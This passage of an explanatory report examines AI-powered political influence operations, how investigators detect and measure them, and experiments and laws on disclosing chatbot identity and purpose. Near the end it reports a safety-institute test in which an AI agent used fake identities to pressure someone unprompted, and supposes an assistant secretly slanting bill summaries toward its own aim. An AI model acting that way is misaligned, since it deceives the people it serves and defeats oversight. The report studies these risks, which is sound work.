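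Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried, so far without success, to find out who was behind them. The company stood to gain from the posts, but so did its shareholders and its Chinese customers, so knowing who benefits doesn't identify the sponsor. The Midas Project isn't neutral either, because it supports the calls for AI safety that the accounts attacked, but it links to archived copies of many posts so readers can check the wording and times.

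Shared factual errors are better evidence of coordination than shared opinions. In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a Republican-backed bill to restrict exports of advanced chips. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) called the effort coordinated but slapdash. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the bill had attracted little notice since December, and then a wave of posts appeared on one Thursday with similar wording and some of the same errors. Many people might dislike a bill for their own reasons, but they would rarely all get the same fact wrong unless they shared a source. That source could be one popular post rather than a campaign. The order of the posts would help distinguish the two, since an error that spread by copying should appear first in one person's post and then among that person's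 followers.

### Following the money

Real people with real followers can take part in a hidden campaign, and checks on text and identity will not flag them. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Few of the posts mentioned a sponsor.

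The evidence came from the links, which usually passed through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article. The address included a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many of the links also ended in a tag that named Urban Legend, a marketing firm, as the visitor's source. An archived copy of the firm's website code contained its terms, under which it pays influencers for "conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links had also posted an invitation to sign up with the firm.

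This is much better evidence of a paid campaign than similar wording, because a code that credits each click to a particular person has little purpose unless somebody is counting. It doesn't prove that every post earned money, and it identifies only the firm, which declined to comment and has many clients, some with conflicting aims. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* notes that nothing conclusively links Nvidia to the campaigns. An investigator would need contracts, invoices or a witness to identify the client.

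Investigators can also lose a source of evidence by using it. Cybernews reports that Urban Legend appeared to change its redirects after the Midas Project contacted it, so the same method may not work next time.

Investigators who find a common operator can still misjudge its purpose. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots*, which relays a *New York Times* investigation, describes about a thousand AI-run accounts linked to the company IntelEye. Some supported Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and others opposed him. IntelEye said it was doing defensive research and does not run influence campaigns. Posting on both sides is consistent with that explanation, but also with practising for future clients.

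Outside events can sometimes test claims about hidden campaigns. When strikes hit data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting right-wing movements in Germany, Britain and the United States had stopped posting. If many such accounts had depended on those data centres, they should have stopped together. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. This undermines the viral claim, but it doesn't show that none of the accounts were Russian, because they could have been running elsewhere.

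### Measuring how far an operation spreads

A large operation may reach hardly anyone. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and recalls alarming numbers of fake accounts that turned out to have spent months posting to nobody. It may also be that only a few of a network's accounts are trying to influence a given debate. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* reports that X found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, but only 200 of them were posting in ways that could distort the American debate on AI and energy.

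View counts are not reliable either. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* describes a pro-Russian network whose fake videos gained up to 200,000 views within an hour, then abruptly stopped gaining any. One had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. Most of the accounts that posted the videos had few followers and had been inactive for years. The odd view counts helped researchers recognise the network, but they also mean that people may have accounted for hardly any of the views.

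The Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses in its reports on influence operations, avoids some of these problems by rating an operation by where its message has spread instead of how many accounts posted it.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading on any of them |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
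| 4 | Mainstream news media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

OpenAI's first report, in 2024, covered five operations that had used its models, and Tadepalli points out that none scored above 2. Many operations in OpenAI's reports used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

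The scale is more useful for judging campaigns aimed at the public than those aimed at a few officials. A letter sent directly to a committee can affect a vote without spreading on any platform. The Times of Israel describes an Iranian network of AI accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and had about 80,000 followers. The network was meant to change how politicians and journalists judged public opinion. It could succeed without persuading any voters if a few aides mistook the accounts for constituents. A score would reflect that success only if somebody traced the resulting decision back to the accounts.

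### The operations nobody caught

Most of the operations that investigators can study are ones somebody caught. If careless operations are easier to catch, the known ones will tend to be less competent than those that remain undetected.

Suppose there are 100 operations, 80 careless and 20 careful. Investigators catch 48 of the careless ones (60%) and one of the careful ones (5%). If none of the careless operations work and half of the careful ones do, 10 of the 100 succeed, but at most one of those is among the 49 known cases. Investigators could describe every known case accurately and still wrongly conclude that influence operations almost never work.

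Some real operations have gone unnoticed. Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) describes about 70 AI-powered fake news sites that published at least 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, its conflict and its relations with Rwanda. Anthropic attributed the sites to a French advertising agency. A fact-checker in Kinshasa said his organisation had not recognised the operation's full extent until Anthropic revealed it. The moderators of the Reddit forum learned of the Zurich team's AI accounts because the researchers told them, which a real sponsor would have no reason to do. Both the Zurich team and Weiss made their software wait for random intervals between posts, a simple precaution that any sponsor could copy.

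AI companies can find operations that outsiders would miss, because they have records of what people asked their models to do. Excélsior's *Anthropic vincula a Emiratos con operación de IA contra expertos* reports that Anthropic linked one such operation, with high confidence, to the government of the United Arab Emirates. The operators had used Claude to write testimony from two people about the war in Sudan, under the name of a real Sudanese organisation, so that the United Nations would think it came from independent local witnesses. They also prepared files to discredit UN experts. The records showed the plan in unusual detail, but Anthropic could not determine whether any of this material was delivered or affected a decision.

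A company has such records only for its own models. The Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns in the *New York Times* investigation used Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run privately. Social media companies and US intelligence noticed these campaigns anyway. An operator trying to avoid attention would still have good reason to choose such a model, so the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic report may come from less careful operators.

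The bias could also run the other way. When an operation reaches millions of people, more of them can notice something wrong, and journalists are more likely to investigate it. If success attracted enough attention, the known cases would look more effective than the unknown ones. This seems more likely for a viral video than for a few well-placed letters.

Comparing independent investigations can give a rough estimate of how many operations remain hidden. Suppose one team finds 40 operations and another finds 30, including 12 (30%) of the first team's. If the second team also found 30% of all operations, there are about 100, of which the two teams together have found 58. Biologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some operations are hard for everyone to find, and those operations matter most here.

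### Would a large effect show up anyway?

A large change in public opinion is hard to hide, even for an operation that can hide its accounts. As Tadepalli argues about the midterms, if undetected AI campaigns had moved millions of voters, the polls or the results should have shown something strange. Likewise, a campaign that got many people to donate should cause a jump in recorded donations. This reasoning doesn't depend on catching anyone, so it avoids the selection problem, and it makes a huge hidden effect on elections unlikely.

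Comparing polls can't rule out small effects. Two polls would each need about 39,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in support, but most polls have around 1,000. Two hidden campaigns on opposite sides might also both change people's minds but cancel each other out in the totals.

The argument is weaker still for legislators. A sponsor who needs two votes on an obscure amendment doesn't have to move public opinion, so the campaign wouldn't show up in polls. An investigator could look for votes that broke with everything a member had previously said about the subject, then ask what the member had read beforehand. But a member may break with her record because of a deal, a promise or a sincere change of mind. And if she had never taken a position on the subject, her vote would look normal even if the letters had determined it.

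## Disclosure: what labels and warnings do, and what the law requires

Voters and officials would have less need to detect AI persuasion if sponsors had to disclose it. An identity disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI, while an intent disclosure tells them what the sponsor has instructed the AI to persuade them of, and how. Laws on chatbots mostly require only identity disclosure, but the best direct comparison suggests that only intent disclosure weakens persuasion.

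### A label and a statement of purpose

That comparison comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers gave the chatbot the fact-based instructions that had worked best in the earlier British experiments, including an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

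One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying that their partner was a chatbot, then a banner repeating this throughout the conversation. For a third group, the card also gave the chatbot's instructions and the position it would argue for, and said it had been told to hide its purpose. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it could not adapt.

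| Disclosure | People | Average change in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | +12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | +13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 497 | +6.3 |

The intent disclosure reduced the change in support by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The claim that it halved persuasion is less certain, because the study had no comparison group that discussed an unrelated topic. If support would have risen by 2 points anyway, the disclosure cut the chatbot's own effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about 60%.

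Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the label made a practical difference, because a small study can easily produce a non-significant result even when a real effect exists. Before collecting data, they decided to treat the label as equivalent to no label if they could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, they estimated an effect of 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies between −3.7 and 3.7, so the result met their standard for equivalence.

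The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the method combines two tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One checks whether the effect could be as low as −3.7, and the other whether it could be as high as 3.7. The label could still have an effect of a point or two.

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. In the group without a label, 98% also said they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% remembered a label that the researchers had never shown them.

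Other studies suggest that an identity label would make little difference to persuasion even where people can't otherwise tell that they're dealing with an AI, as on the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers ran their accounts. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages changed people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which a chatbot was about as persuasive when people believed it was human.

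Identity labels still have some value despite these results, because people want to know whom they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't make them any harder to persuade. The Reddit users objected to the hidden automation itself, whether or not it had changed their minds.

### What people did when they knew the purpose

People who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no disclosure (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0). Based on a search for phrases such as "not convinced", 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, about twice the share in the other groups. They were not detectably angrier than people who saw only the label.

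On a seven-point scale, they also rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable than people who saw only the label did, and their support for penalties against it was 0.35 points higher. A campaign would therefore have reason to avoid intent disclosure, since it would lose persuasive power and some goodwill.

Only 79% of the people who saw the intent disclosure remembered it afterwards. If it affected only those who remembered it, its effect on them was about 8.6 points. The researchers also estimated a reduction on each of the 60 policies, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds because, with only about 25 people per policy, their method pulls each estimate towards the overall average.

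Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge several limits. They chose policies on which AI had been persuasive before and tested one model with one set of instructions on British adults. People may also stop noticing a disclosure they see every day. Participants had to stay for at least two rounds, so the experiment can't show how many voters would ignore a campaign's message once they knew its purpose.

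The disclosure also revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to conceal the aim, so the experiment can't show which of these reduced persuasion. The instructions to conceal may have been the most alarming. If a law required intent disclosure, an honest campaign would have no reason to give its chatbot those instructions, and its disclosure might reduce persuasion by less than 6.8 points.

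### General warnings

A warning can weaken a chatbot's influence without revealing that chatbot's purpose. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

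In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced the change in their views by 1.8 points on a 0–100 scale that also counted which of two housing charities they wanted to receive $100. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, although the confidence interval just included zero. The reduction was 3.5 points in a third group, who also learned which side the AI would take.

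Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The average reduction was 2.1 points, less than a third of the reduction from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure. The percentage is less certain than the difference in points, because the chatbots usually argued against people's existing views, and some people with strong views would have given a more moderate answer when asked again anyway. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

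A milder notice had no detectable effect on persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT, instructed not to make up evidence, tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Before the conversation, some people read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts and are not a definitive source on contested issues. The data are compatible with the notice reducing persuasion by up to about 17%, but not by 48%.

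Other participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training text leaned towards the party they opposed, which reduced persuasion by 23%. A stronger version, which added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party, reduced it by 28%. Among participants who saw no message, 34.4% gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger version.

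| What people learned before the conversation | Effect on persuasion | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| They are talking to an AI | None detected | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it | None detected | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| The AI leans towards the other party | 23–28% less | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| People can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate | About 46% less | Orchinik and Rand |
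| This AI has orders to change your mind, and these are its instructions | About half | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |

The messages that worked gave people a reason to think the AI might be taking a side, while those that failed said only that it was a machine or might be wrong. This fits a long-standing psychological theory that people resist persuasion more when they recognise it. It would also explain why telling people which side the AI was taking had no detectable extra effect in Orchinik and Rand's experiment, since the general warning would already have made them suspicious. The explanation is still tentative, because no experiment has compared all five messages, and the experiments used different models, topics and ways of measuring attitudes.

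### Suspicion of accurate advice

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warnings made people less willing to give up beliefs that most economists reject. So a warning that can protect people from a misleading sponsor can also stop them from learning something true. Ideally, warnings would make people better at telling good arguments from bad ones, but none of these experiments shows that they do.

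Even an accurate warning can be one-sided. DiGiuseppe and Robison showed Republicans a picture of Altman with Nancy Pelosi, a former Democratic Speaker of the House, and Democrats a picture of him with Donald Trump. The photographs and the donations and remarks described beside them were all real, but each group saw only the facts that would make it suspicious. A company that disliked an assistant's accurate summary of a bill could discredit the assistant in the same way.

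The stronger message also reduced people's support for politicians using AI to gather information about policy, and slightly lowered their general trust in chatbots. Orchinik and Rand's warning had no detectable effect on trust in AI. Warnings about what sponsors can do with AI may therefore have smaller side effects than claims that an assistant belongs to the other side.

### The European rules

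Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, nearly everyone recognised the chatbot without a label, so a provider might argue that its chatbot doesn't need one. Even when a label is required, Article 50 does not oblige a campaign to reveal what it has told the chatbot to argue for.

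Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

A political case would be hard to prove under these conditions. A regulator would have to show that a chatbot changed a decision, which is difficult with a secret ballot or a single vote in a legislature. It would also have to show that the decision was significantly harmful, which people who supported the result would dispute. The ban might not cover a chatbot that hides its sponsor but uses accurate facts. It does cover techniques that distort behaviour whether or not that was their objective, so a regulator might not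 have to prove what the developer wanted, although the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, comes closer to intent disclosure. Advertisements must carry a label that identifies them as political and names the sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to choose the audience, people must also be able to learn the main criteria. The regulation covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that it does not govern AI chatbots but could be a model for rules that do. Their experiment did not test the effect of naming a real sponsor, whose identity might matter more to a legislator than the chatbot's instructions.

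### Campaign texts in American states

California law forbids people to use a bot online to mislead someone in the state about the bot's artificial identity, if they do so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication and influence a vote in an election. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises this law in its analysis of SB 1159.

Many AI campaign texts could fall outside this law. A bot that introduces itself as a virtual assistant, as the one in Wisconsin did, does not hide that it is a bot. A bot that poses as a volunteer but makes only accurate claims might not deceive anyone about the content. It is also unclear whether an ordinary text message counts as online communication. Because the law refers to a vote in an election, it would not apply to a bot that tried to sway a legislator's vote on a bill.

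From January 2027, California's newer chatbot law, AB 1609, will forbid businesses with annual revenue above $500 million from presenting customer-service chatbots as human, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). It doesn't cover political campaigns. Many other states have passed laws on AI in elections, but these mostly concern realistic fake images, audio and video, and it is less clear how they apply to text conversations.

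Even where a law requires an identity label, a voter who reads that she is texting with an AI can't tell whether the campaign wants to record her concerns or change her mind.

### California's law on AI and public comments

SB 1159, the California bill that followed the disputed emails to the South Coast air district, is now law. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no floor votes against it in either chamber, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. It has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

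SB 1159 forbids knowingly using AI to make it look as though a real person had contacted or appeared before a government agency. It also specifies that AI systems, autonomous agents and robots are not "persons" or "members of the public" under seven state laws, including those on public records, open meetings, new regulations and environmental reviews. These laws give the public rights, such as the right to a response to a records request, normally within ten days. The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, told the Los Angeles Times that an AI is not entitled to a response within ten days, or to "three minutes at the school board meeting". An agency may therefore disregard a comment that an AI sent on its own behalf.

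As the committee proposed, the final law exempts people who use AI for their own letters and requests, up to an ordinary volume. Two civil-liberties groups had opposed the bill before this change.

One of them, Oakland Privacy, pointed out that advocacy groups have long sent agencies genuine comments in bulk. The other, the First Amendment Coalition, feared that an agency could avoid a records request by declaring that an AI had sent it. It also worried for journalists and researchers who use AI to send the same request to many agencies. Both groups argued that agencies could already ask people to narrow excessive requests.

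The exception resolves only part of this. A pensioner who asks ChatGPT to improve one letter is clearly safe. A reporter who uses AI to send the same request to 400 cities is less clearly safe, because the law doesn't define an ordinary volume, and 400 requests may be ordinary for a reporter but not for most people. But mass requests do burden cities. The vice mayor of Vacaville told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI-generated records requests were slowing the city's replies to its residents.

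Agencies will also find it hard to enforce the law against letters. The verification tools the law lets them use don't cover text, so those tools might expose a synthetic witness on a video call but not a forged email. In *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, Weinberg (2026) supported the bill but conceded that it would be difficult to verify which comments came from people. Weinberg still thought the bill's statement of principle was important, however well the bill could be enforced.

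SB 1159 sets no penalty for breaking the ban, though other laws may provide one. The ban also doesn't cover a forger who signs other people's names without using AI. CiviClick, the company behind the South Coast emails, denies using AI in that campaign, so even if the new ban had been in force, investigators would have had to prove that it had used AI. The company says it supports the law and already complies with it. SB 1159 also doesn't require anyone to reveal who paid for a campaign, so a company could pay for AI-written letters, get each sender's consent and stay anonymous.

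### Lobbying registers

Lobbying registers could reveal some of these sponsors, but it is unclear whether any register requires lobbyists to declare their use of AI. The US federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires disclosure of the client, the subjects of the lobbying, the money involved and the names of the lobbyists, but not of the software they used.

The act also leaves out much of the activity that AI makes cheaper. It covers direct contact with officials, but groups generally don't have to report what they spend on getting the public to write in. People also don't have to register as lobbyists for a client if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their work for that client. If AI cut a consultant's lobbying for a client from ten hours a week to five, while her other work for that client still took 30, lobbying would fall from 25% of her time to 14%, and she could do the same lobbying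 without registering.

Officials would probably learn very little from a "used AI" checkbox, for the same reason that identity labels fail. Once most lobbyists draft with AI, nearly all of them would tick it. Officials would learn more from a declaration of who paid for a letter campaign, how many people it contacted, and whether the named senders approved the final text, all of which matter whether or not an AI wrote the letters.

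### False disclosures and undisclosed aims

A disclosure rule that depends on sponsors' honesty gives an advantage to those who lie. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, support rose about twice as much among people who didn't know the chatbot's purpose as among those who did. If two rival campaigns used the same chatbot and only one disclosed its purpose, the honest campaign would be at a large disadvantage. If voters had learned to expect a warning from anyone with an agenda, the dishonest campaign could gain even more by falsely claiming to offer neutral information.

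Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the declared instructions with those in the vendor's records, and both with a sample of saved conversations. This might work for a campaign that hires an established texting company, but a foreign operation that runs an open model on its own computers would have no vendor to inspect and no reason to file a disclosure.

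A disclosure can also be false even when the sponsor is honest. A legislature could publish its assistant's full system prompt, including an instruction to summarise bills neutrally, and the summaries could still favour one side because the developer had trained a slant into the model. If the assistant were pursuing an aim of its own, the legislature and the developer might both be unaware that there was anything to disclose. Publishing the instructions might then make matters worse by giving aides a reason to trust the assistant.

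SB 1159 has a similar gap, because its ban applies only to a person who knowingly uses AI to invent a constituent. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure someone, though it had not been instructed to deceive. If an AI agent sent letters under fake identities to a California agency without the AI owner's knowledge, the agency could disregard them once it discovered they were fake, but perhaps nobody would have broken the ban.

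A general warning doesn't depend on the sponsor's honesty or knowledge. A legislature could put one like Orchinik and Rand's beside every answer from its AI assistant, and it would be accurate whether a slant came from a lobbyist, the developer or the AI itself. But their participants saw the warning once, just before a conversation about a political question. An aide who saw it 50 times a day would probably stop reading it, and nobody has tested whether it would help her notice a missing cost in a bill summary.
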